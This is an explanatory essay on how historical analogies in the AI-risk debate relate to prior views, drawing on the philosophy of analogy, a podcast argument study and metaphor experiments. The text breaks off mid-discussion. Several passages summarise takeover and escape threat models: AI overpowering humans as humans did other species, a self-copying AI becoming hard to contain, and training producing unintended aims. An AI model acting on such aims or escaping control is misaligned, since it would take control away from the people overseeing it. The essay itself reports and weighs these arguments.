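# How the Choice of Historical Analogy Tracks Prior Views on AI Risk

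## What is someone claiming when they compare AI to something in the past?

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on history. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely tend to compare AI to electricity, the printing press or the pocket calculator, and they recall earlier panics over new inventions. People who think a catastrophe is likely enough to be a leading concern compare AI to nuclear weapons, pandemics, invasive species, or the arrival of humans among the other primates. We can call the first group optimists and the second pessimists, referring to their views about risk and not their temperament. A precedent is the past case that a speaker compares to AI. Speakers have many precedents to choose from (Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and policy, has catalogued 55 analogies for AI), and they rarely say what they think theirs shows.

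In 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI would transform industry "just as electricity transformed almost everything 100 years ago" (Lynch, 2017). In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, giving a very short case for worry, compared AI to humans appearing among chimpanzees: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Side by side, these well-known remarks make a typical and frustrating exchange, because each speaker could accept the other's history entirely and still disagree about AI.

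Both remarks compress an argument that has five parts. Carlsmith's appears in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page that lays out the reasoning premise by premise. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Of these parts, speakers most often skip the causal mechanism, which is the process that produced the outcome in the precedent and must also operate in AI for the analogy to hold.

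| | Electricity | Humans among chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | The spread of electric power about a century ago | The rise of humans among the other animals |
| Shared features | Usefulness in almost any industry | A newcomer with greater cognitive abilities |
| Causal mechanism | Not stated | Greater cognitive ability decides conflicts between species |
| Outcome | Transport, manufacturing, farming and health care changed | Humans took control and drove some species extinct |
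| Conclusion | AI will change almost every industry | Humans will lose control of the future to AI |

The electricity column has a gap, and its conclusion is about industry, not safety. Ng did dismiss fears of an AI takeover in the same talk, but for reasons unrelated to the analogy. AI in 2017 was very limited compared with human intelligence, and Ng saw no clear path to a sentient machine. Anyone who hears "the new electricity" as reassurance has therefore added the claim that electricity never escaped its users' control. That claim needs its own mechanism, presumably that a power grid has no aims and doesn't work out ways to avoid being switched off. Pessimists deny that this is true of advanced AI.

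People who use the chimpanzee comparison do claim a mechanism, but they disagree about what it is. AI Impacts quotes several of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch, and answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. Richard Ngo argues that AI will become better than people at the tasks people use to maintain control, but his argument applies only if the systems don't want to obey. Sam Altman of OpenAI says the trouble comes when two species want the same thing and only one can have it. A test of whether AI can plan around an opponent would bear on Bostrom's version, but it wouldn't show whether the systems want to obey, which Ngo's version depends on.

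### How an argument by analogy works

Philosophers call the precedent the source and the new case the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument by analogy: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true. The form also allows far too many inferences, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same color as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

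The bare form lacks any account of which similarities matter. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, began to develop one in 1966. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha 2015) reproduces her simplest case, in which somebody wonders whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth's features are listed in one column and the moon's in another. The Earth is spherical, has an atmosphere and has humans. The moon is spherical and has no atmosphere, and its entry for humans is a question mark. Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. She called the relations within a column vertical, and these are usually causal, such as the dependence of human life on air. The vertical relations determine how much weight each horizontal one should get. Because humans need air, the moon's lack of an atmosphere is close to decisive. The shared roundness is irrelevant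 because it has no bearing on whether anyone lives in a place.

Hesse therefore required a causal link within the source. This requirement is too strict, because Benjamin Franklin reasoned well without such a link in 1749. Lightning and laboratory electricity agreed in twelve observed respects, and metal points attracted the laboratory kind, so he proposed an experiment to see whether they would attract lightning as well. The requirement is also too lax. In *Analogy*, the philosopher of physics John Norton (2011) points out that several famous failed analogies had a good causal link in the source. For example, waves in water and sound waves in air do need a medium to carry them. Physicists inferred that light needs one too, called it the ether, and had to give it up after Einstein.

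*Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), argues that listeners who understand an analogy carry over relations between things and drop the attributes of the things themselves. Told that a battery is like a reservoir, they ignore the shape of both and understand that each stores energy and releases it to drive something else. This is also why people don't try to refute Carlsmith by pointing out that computers are not primates. Listeners drop some relations too. When the atom is compared to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not the fact that it is hotter. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction and orbit constrain one another, and temperature plays no part in that system.

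A well-connected match can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the planetary scientist Christopher McKay, who suggested that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet ancient Mars was probably the better place for life, because cold makes life less likely. Structure mapping describes how people read a comparison, but a reader still has to ask whether each matched factor makes the conclusion more or less likely.

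Paul Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, offers the most usable standard for that job. Anyone making a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalized. In practice, the speaker must state how the shared features are linked to the outcome in the precedent, and there must be no known reason why the same link could not hold in the new case. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, allows the link to be causal, predictive, explanatory, functional or statistical, so Franklin's analogy qualifies after all. Bartha also pictures the argument as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate, who supplies the link, and a polite, moderately skeptical critic, who looks for a disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between the precedent and AI that bears on the conclusion, which most differences do not.

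The comparison to electricity, when offered as reassurance, fails this standard until someone supplies the missing step in the argument. The chimpanzee argument does better because it is specific enough to criticize. AI Impacts lists three objections. First, elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. Second, calculators are better than any human at arithmetic but have no power over anyone, so "cognitive abilities" is too vague a phrase to support the argument. Third, humans may owe their position more to communication and stored culture than to individual intelligence.

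The point about culture is the most serious of these, and Vinding (2020) develops it at length in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Humans today differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and a technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls both of these steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. Early humans presumably had much the same potential for science and mathematics as people now, but they had no culture to teach them, and humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees over thousands of years of cultural growth. A more capable AI could refine physics or harvest more energy, but humans already have physics and power stations. If that is right, the chimpanzee argument is wrong about what gave humans their advantage, and the actual cause does not carry over to AI.

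This argument gives good reason to doubt that AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees, who have no abstract theories of other minds. It is much weaker against the conclusion about control, and Vinding's own chess figures suggest why. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. Vinding presents this gap of some 700 points as small, because a beginner is about 2,500 points below the champion. But a player 700 points behind wins about 1.5 percent of the time, even if they understand the game thoroughly.

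Pessimists can also reply that an AI system that learns from human writing starts with a good deal of human culture, so if culture was the source of human power, AI does not obviously lack it. Vinding's narrower claim seems to deserve more weight. The gap between chimpanzees and modern humans took a whole civilization to develop, so it is a poor guide to what a single improved mind would achieve suddenly and alone. Vinding adds that none of this justifies complacency.

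### Four uses of a precedent

People compare AI to something in the past for at least four purposes, and these require such different evidence that the same comparison can succeed for one purpose and fail for the rest.

Sometimes the precedent only illustrates an idea. The claim that AI is the new electricity, and so will be found in every trade, needs almost no support from the historical record. In insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017), Ng calls the comparison an analogy and lists agriculture, transportation, communication and manufacturing as industries that electricity transformed. But he expects AI to do the same because AI technology has advanced far enough to show a clear path, which is evidence about AI rather than electricity.

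A possibility proof requires more. It uses a single past case to show that something can happen, without showing how often it does. An example is "One species has already taken control from all the others, so a more capable newcomer can do it." One well-documented case is enough, provided it really is a case of the thing in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses of "plausible": a claim may deserve investigation, or it may have some degree of probability. An argument can establish the first without estimating the second. Carlsmith seems to want roughly the first, and describes the species argument as far from airtight but a good intuition pump. The argument is a fair answer to someone who thinks AI takeover is absurd, but not to someone who thinks it is very improbable.

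People often estimate a probability from frequencies: "No earlier general-purpose technology has wiped out humanity, so AI probably won't either." This argument needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases that AI is said to belong to, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Electricity is only one case. The speaker must list the others, including any that turned out badly, and justify putting AI in this class rather than another. Justifying the class is usually the difficult step, because the base rate depends on it. No invention has caused human extinction, but existing species have fared much worse when a more capable species arrived. The speaker can calculate how much a given number of cases without a disaster proves, but that calculation doesn't determine which class AI belongs in.

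Finally, a speaker may claim that the same process is at work in both cases: "Humans overcame the other apes by foreseeing resistance and planning around it, and AI will be able to do that to us." The number of past cases hardly matters for this kind of claim. The speaker has to show that humans prevailed through foresight rather than, say, accumulated tools. The speaker also has to show that AI systems will have such foresight and turn it against people, which research on primates cannot settle.

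Norton would extend that demand to all analogical inference. He thinks an analogy is good because some fact covers both cases, not because the argument has a particular general form. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from the shadows there because light casts shadows the same way on the moon as on the Earth. Bartha objects that people often use an analogy to find the covering fact, so Norton's rule would throw out many respectable arguments when they are most useful. Bartha seems right about choosing hypotheses to investigate, but Norton's demand is safer for predicting what AI will do.

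How much a disanalogy matters depends on what the analogy is used for. People build AI, but chimpanzees did not build humans. (Carlsmith's line gets around this by imagining that they did.) This difference doesn't affect the analogy as an illustration, and it barely weakens the claim that losing control to something more capable is possible. It matters a great deal to a claim about mechanism, because a builder may be able to decide what its creation wants. The question is then whether AI developers can in fact do so, and the chimpanzee analogy can't help answer it.

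### Causing a belief and supporting it

The discussion so far has been about whether a precedent supports a belief, which is a logical question. A separate, psychological question is whether analogies cause people's beliefs about AI or people pick precedents to match beliefs they already hold. Bartha finds the same division in the scholarly literature, between theories of which analogical arguments deserve acceptance and models of how people come up with them. The models cannot replace the theories, because the same mental process produces both good and bad arguments.

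Some evidence suggests that the precedents that come to mind are not the ones with the best-matched mechanism. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which Trench and Minervino gave people scenarios that paralleled the plots of films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to write a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30 percent when the surface resemblance was low. A result like this helps explain why an analogy is popular, but it doesn't show whether the analogy is good.

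A comparison can hold even when the speaker obviously went looking for it, so the two questions should be kept separate. Lawyers routinely look for comparisons that help their clients. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. Victims of later accidents had every motive to claim that their cases were similar, but the courts decided on the facts. A court accepted the comparison for a lift that collapsed after a negligent repair. The comparison failed for a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

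An advocate's motive weakens an argument more when the argument rests on a count of precedents. If an advocate cites one precedent for its mechanism, a critic can check the claim whatever the motive. But an advocate who lists ten reassuring technologies, or ten disasters, has picked the cases to fit a conclusion, so the proportion that turned out well or badly is very weak evidence until someone else compiles the list.

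## Which precedents do optimists and pessimists cite?

The table gives some of the best-known comparisons from each side, optimists first, with the conclusion that each speaker drew.

| Speaker | Date | Precedent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | 2017 | Electricity | AI will transform almost every industry |
| Marc Andreessen | 2023 | Panics over electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet | People should stop panicking about AI |
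| Sam Altman | 2023 | Calculators in schools | Schools will adapt to AI-written text |
| Yann LeCun | 2023 to 2026 | The printing press | AI will spread knowledge, and restricting it is a mistake |
| Stuart Russell | 2019 | Gorillas and humans | People may lose control to more intelligent machines |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | Nuclear war | Rival states should be able to agree on limits to AI |
| Extinction statement | 2023 | Pandemics and nuclear war | Preventing extinction from AI deserves a similar priority |
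| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | Natural selection | AI will end up with aims that its makers did not intend |

The table is a selection, so it shows that the two camps favor different precedents but not how consistently. The last column also shows that these precedents contradict each other less often than one would expect from camps that disagree so sharply. Altman's and LeCun's remarks, like Ng's about electricity, were mostly not about catastrophe, and a pessimist could agree with much of what they said. Hinton took the danger of AI for granted and used the nuclear comparison to talk about diplomacy.

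### Precedents that reassure

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the broadest version of the optimists' case in June 2023, in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words that urged people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, Andreessen claims that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic, which he defines as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society or both. He calls such a panic irrational by nature because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria.

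This analogy compares two groups of worried people rather than two technologies. If fear of radio spread by contagion, fear of AI may be spreading the same way, and then the number of frightened people is poor evidence of danger. But true beliefs can spread by contagion too. The list also leaves out the atomic bomb, which surely mattered and which people had good reason to fear. Andreessen acknowledges at least part of the problem in his manifesto, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often ones that also did a great deal of good, so a panic doesn't prove that there is nothing to worry about.

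Pessimists make the same kind of argument about their opponents. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) compares AI developers who dismiss the danger to the tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and to the oil companies that denied a link between fossil fuels and climate change. He also lists names that skeptics have called people like him, including "luddite" and "technopanic". The tobacco and oil comparisons are again about people. A conflict of interest is a reason to discount someone's reassurances, but it doesn't show that the product is dangerous.

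LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, compared AI to earlier technologies in June 2023. He told the BBC that it would bring "a new renaissance for humanity", much as the printing press and the internet had transformed society. In the same interview, reported by Digital Trends, he called the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control "preposterously ridiculous", arguing that any such system would run in a data center with an off switch. Like Ng in 2017, he used the historical comparison to support the hope of large benefits and a separate claim about the machines to answer fears about AI.

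In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that the printing press had let people with bad intentions spread misinformation, as AI might, but that the benefits were so overwhelming that society might choose to live with the risks. He added that this trade-off doesn't work for people who think the risks are existential, and that they are making a big jump. He seems right about the trade-off, so the printing press can't settle the dispute about extinction, even for him. The analogy is about ordinary harms, and it only works for people who already accept that AI's risks are of that kind.

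By 2026 LeCun was using the same precedent against companies such as Anthropic, which he accused of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he made the accusation at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair. He said the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the printing press, but it still brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He repeated the comparison in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, which includes the phrase "medieval obscurantism" and is transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). In both speeches, his comparison depends as much on the would-be censors as on the press, and his conclusion is about who should be allowed to publish AI models.

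People draw more modest conclusions from the more modest precedents. Calculators come up mainly in arguments about homework. In January 2023 Altman said that schools had adapted to calculators by changing what they tested and would have to do the same for generated text, though he acknowledged that AI was a more extreme case. Ng's claims were also modest when he compared AI to electricity. According to insideHPC, he expected AI to matter most in entertainment, retail and logistics.

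### Precedents that warn

The comparison with other primates is usually called the gorilla problem, a name that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas now depend for their survival on what humans do, and Russell says people might end up in the same position once machines are much more intelligent than they are. Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, is blunter. RBC-Ukraine quotes him saying that anyone who wants to know what life is like below the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". These precedents point to different outcomes. Humans pushed gorillas toward extinction largely by accident, by taking over their habitat, but they breed chickens by the billion because chickens are useful. The chicken comparison therefore suggests that people would be subjugated, and gives no reason to expect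 extinction.

Hinton used the Cold War as evidence that enemies can cooperate when they share a danger. In May 2023 he told CNN that he had not signed a petition to pause AI research, because people in China would carry on if people in America stopped. He then argued that the United States and China should be able to reach an agreement, because everyone would lose if AI took over, just as everyone loses a nuclear war (BigDATAwire, 2023). The comparison assumes that AI could take over, so it gives people who doubt this no reason to change their minds.

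The extinction statement of May 2023, signed by hundreds of experts including Hinton and Altman, makes a weaker claim still. Its 22 words, printed in Fortune (2023), call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories used these disasters to indicate the size of the risk, without saying that AI resembles a virus or a bomb or would kill people in a similar way. People in the debate often refer to nuclear weapons for this purpose. According to a chart from Stanford's AI Index in BigDATAwire's article, more than a third of AI researchers thought that artificial general intelligence could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

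Carlsmith has suggested an engineered virus as a better analogy, because an AI that got out would become "harder and harder to contain". This analogy includes a causal mechanism, unlike the statement's mention of pandemics. A virus is hard to contain because it copies itself, and software can be copied too. The comparison depends on whether an AI system could obtain enough computers to run its copies and whether people could find and delete those copies.

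Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, cite human evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented artificial sweeteners and birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a training process can produce a mind with aims quite different from the ones it was selected for. This is the pessimists' most ambitious precedent because it is meant to explain why AI would go wrong, not only how bad that would be.

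None of these precedents has a fixed meaning. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas's survey of 55 analogies for the Institute for Law & AI, lists what each one emphasizes to policymakers and groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what side effects it has. Many are not historical, such as AI as a brain, a black box, a judge or an alien. The survey lists nuclear weapons as an example of a "critical strategic asset", which draws attention to arms races and proliferation. It lists electricity as a "generally enabling technology", but this comparison also gives policymakers reasons to worry, including inequality and a shift in value between capital and labor. Maas does not rank the analogies, and suggests that different ones may suit different purposes.

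### The arguments in 493 podcast episodes

Collecting quotations can't show how often optimists and pessimists appeal to history, or how much of their case depends on it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, version dated September 29, 2026) offers a more systematic view. It studies the Lex Fridman Podcast, which interviews researchers, executives and writers, typically for two to three hours. The study covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, with two missing.

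Language models did most of the reading. At each stage, DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 guest appearances. Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral) and 120 concerned jobs (66 optimistic, 36 pessimistic and 18 neutral).

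The models also sorted the premises into five types. Factual premises describe what is or was the case, forecasts describe what will be, and causal premises state that one thing leads to another. Definitional premises fix what a term means, and evaluative premises call something good or bad. For example, LeCun's argument that catastrophic risks are manageable includes a forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and a causal premise that good AI systems can be used against rogue ones. The models added any premise that an argument needed but the guest had left unsaid. About three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such premise.

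The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different person, then used the models to check whether one person could hold both. The two conclusions were incompatible in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs on existential risk (82 percent), but in only 869 of 2,358 pairs on jobs (37 percent). Most of the disagreements about jobs are therefore not contradictions. For instance, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both say that machines will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about who will gain and whether governments need to step in.

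Within each contradictory pair, the models looked for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same thing. They labeled a divergence a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other differences, and a derivative if it would not. The researchers then compared each type's share of the roots with a baseline, its share of all the premises in the two arguments. The two shares would match if people disagreed about everything equally.

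| Type of premise | Jobs: share of roots | Jobs: baseline | Existential risk: share of roots | Existential risk: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 47.8% | 18.9% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Causal | 37.8% | 29.0% | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Factual | 7.5% | 33.8% | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 6.7% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 16.6% |

On jobs, forecasts account for two and a half times their expected share of the disagreement. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 18 to 40 percentage points, which is wide but well above zero. Facts, which in this scheme include claims about the past, account for very little of the disagreement. This suggests that pessimists rarely dispute that earlier technologies created new jobs, but deny that AI will do the same. Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute as continuity against rupture, in which optimists rely on historical precedent and pessimists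 answer that AI breaks the pattern because it extends to cognitive work.

Hinton and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are on opposite sides of this disagreement, though neither has special knowledge of economic history that the other lacks. In November 2025, according to Futurism's *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, Hinton told Senator Bernie Sanders that past technological revolutions created new classes of jobs, but that people who lost their work to AI would have nowhere to go. In May 2026, LeCun was still rejecting warnings of a jobs apocalypse (Fortune, 2026).

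History seems to play a smaller role in the supplementary tables than the summary implies. The tables group the arguments by causal mechanism, listing 25 mechanisms for optimists about jobs and 13 for pessimists. The most common optimistic mechanism, with 17 speakers, is that automating routine tasks frees people for better work. Koçak and colleagues present it as an appeal to precedent, but the steps they list don't mention the past. Eight speakers argue that new jobs have historically made up for lost ones, and another five say that retraining and other policies got people through earlier technological revolutions.

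Only two of the speakers who are pessimistic about jobs explicitly argue that AI will break the historical pattern. Others cite history to support their pessimism, but choose different precedents from the optimists. One says that new technology in weak labor markets such as trucking has tended to reduce workers' skills and wages, and another cites the car's effect on saddle makers.

On existential risk, the researchers describe the split as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control it. Ten speakers see no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and five argue that AI lacks the drive to dominate because people design it, whereas natural selection shaped humans. Pessimists see AI as a process whose results people cannot foresee. Twelve speakers fear a superintelligence with goals that leave no place for humans, and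 ten fear that technology in general is advancing beyond human control.

Few of the mechanisms in this debate include a historical precedent. On the optimistic side, two speakers argue that complex technologies become safer through gradual improvement, and two argue that humanity has repeatedly come close to destroying itself and grown more resilient. Two more blame a century of robot fiction for people's fears. On the pessimistic side, six speakers say that the absence of a past catastrophe has made people complacent, and four describe an uprising like the fictional ones in *Frankenstein* or *Terminator*. Gorillas, pandemics and the atomic bomb do not appear in any of the pessimists' 32 mechanisms. Speakers on the optimistic side do mention nuclear weapons, as a more pressing danger than AI, as a danger that AI might help to remove, and as an analogy that one speaker rejects.

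Pessimists on the podcast may still have mentioned the bomb. The models reduced each argument to causal steps and could easily have dropped an illustration. But if they did, the argument could be stated without it. Similarly, the argument that the researchers reproduce from Andreessen's 2023 interview on the podcast doesn't mention moral panics. The argument there is that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and self-contradictory.

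The researchers' comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy comes closest to a direct clash of precedents. LeCun argues that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them over decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible and so isn't a historical precedent. The models coded this clash as derivative, meaning that it would go away if the two agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. That is doubtful, because Yampolskiy's complaint is that the software would have to remain free of bugs for a century or more, and slow progress wouldn't remove that requirement.

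A more persuasive result from the same comparison concerns LeCun's claim that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance. The models coded this exchange as a root. The historical record supports part of LeCun's argument, but the two disagree about whether a record of recoverable mistakes applies to a mistake that nobody could recover from.

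All of these figures come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and leans toward technologists. They also describe only what people said, and Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons someone gives in public may not be the ones that led them to their view. The machine coding is imperfect too. Of the conflicts over jobs in the final count, only about 69 percent were found by both of the models that worked separately. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against the models' summaries, not the interviews. The broad headings, such as continuity against rupture, are the researchers' interpretation of the results.

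The study also doesn't measure the correlation between the precedents people choose and the risk they estimate. The models labeled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, but they did not record a probability and had no category for historical precedents. The surveys of analogies don't measure this correlation either. Severin Field's survey of AI experts sorts people by whether they picture AI as a tool or as an agent, which is related but not the same. A direct test would ask many people for both a precedent and a probability. Even then, the probabilities would be rough. Hinton puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 percent, and in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* he describes such numbers as "all just gut feelings".

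### People who don't fit the pattern

Altman is the most obvious exception. He has compared AI to the calculator, and he told Fridman that every technological revolution eliminates some jobs and creates others. He also signed the extinction statement, and in 2023 he and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. These precedents concern different questions, so citing both isn't necessarily inconsistent. Someone can expect new jobs to replace the old ones in most futures and still think that a few futures end in disaster. But a listener can't infer Altman's view of the risk from any one of his comparisons, and people who invoke nuclear weapons may be building AI as fast as they can.

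Hinton has qualified his own comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked whether he would stop AI development altogether, he said he didn't know, because "it's not like nuclear weapons, which are only good for bad things", and AI could do tremendous good in health care and education. In the same interview, he said humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to take the dangers seriously. His precedent changed from the bomb to a reactor accident, but he remained a pessimist.

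Scholars who use the nuclear precedent often aren't predicting a disaster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Some of the most useful lessons concern failures, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one of the reviewed accounts, it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz argues that such lessons don't require AI to closely resemble a nuclear weapon. A researcher can learn from the Baruch Plan while thinking that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction.

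The podcast data also contain many mixed cases. The researchers discarded 40 pairs on existential risk, and 18 on jobs, because the same person had supplied both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion. Some conclusions are optimistic on one question and pessimistic on another. Sergey Levine, who works on robotics, said that present-day AI risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The models coded this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

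Critics of AI's present harms are harder to place than any of these. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a problem statement by MIRI, Andreessen's later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI affects marginalized communities. MIRI warns of extinction and wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen sees technology as the solution to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. DAIR rejects both outlooks as distractions from surveillance, exploited labor and discrimination, and argues that people should sometimes refuse to build a system.

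People who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies can disagree about whether that is good news, which the division into optimists and pessimists hides. Andreessen and DAIR both expect AI to continue an existing history, but Andreessen sees a history of growth, while DAIR sees one of inequality that AI will entrench unless people organize against it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", also expect continuity, though they don't expect it to be painless. MIRI, by contrast, expects a break, because AI itself would take over the work of science and invention. This comparison uses only one text per camp, which is a thin basis for generalizing.

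## Does the precedent shape the view, or does the view select the precedent?

Optimists and pessimists could end up with different precedents in at least three ways. The precedent may produce the belief, as when someone who first hears of AI as the new electricity comes to expect what electricity brought. The belief may select the precedent, as when someone who already fears AI looks through history for a case that ended badly. Or a third factor may produce both, most plausibly a prior picture of what AI is. Someone who pictures AI as a tool will find electricity an apt comparison and think catastrophe unlikely, while someone who pictures it as an agent with its own aims will think of what humans have done to gorillas and worry. In that case, neither person needs to have inferred the risk from the precedent or chosen the precedent to fit the risk.

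More quotations won't separate these explanations, because all three predict the same correlation. They differ about what should happen when something changes.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| The precedent produces the belief | People who receive different precedents at random go on to give different estimates of the risk |
| The belief selects the precedent | People whose estimate changes for another reason, such as news about AI, then favor a different precedent |
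| A picture of AI produces both | Among people who picture AI in the same way, those who cite different precedents give similar estimates |

All three could be partly true, even of the same person. Much of the useful evidence comes from experiments about crime, war and lawsuits, so it applies to AI only if people reason about AI in roughly the same way.

### Giving people a comparison

Irrelevant resemblances can sway even people who know a subject well. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In another study, irrelevant similarities to past crises influenced how 42 political science students recommended responding to an invented international crisis. The students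 can't have had a prior view of the invented crisis, so this is some evidence that a precedent can shape a view. But they presumably had views about the use of force in general, and 42 people is a small sample.

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then proposed remedies in their own words. Among those who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The others proposed finding the root causes or reforming society, for example by improving education. One would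 expect this difference if people took the comparisons seriously, because a separate group, asked about a literal beast and a literal virus, wanted to hunt the beast down and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading.

In further experiments, changing only one word, from "beast" to "virus", produced a similar gap (71 percent against 54). Thinking of a synonym for one of those words before reading a report that used neither made no difference, so the effect depended on applying the word to crime. People who read about a beast were also more likely to ask for information about police and prisons rather than schools and the economy (40 percent against 22), which could reinforce a first impression. When the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report, it had no detectable effect on the information people asked for. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping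 how readers interpret what comes after it.

If that is right, and if it carries over to AI, a precedent should matter most to people who have heard little about the subject, and much less to veterans such as Hinton and LeCun. People would also often fail to notice the effect on themselves. Only 3 percent of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them. Most cited the crime figures, which were identical in both versions.

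There is some doubt about whether the effect exists. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the one-word version of the report also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which a reader could take as continuing either metaphor. They wrote a version without those phrases and a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading.

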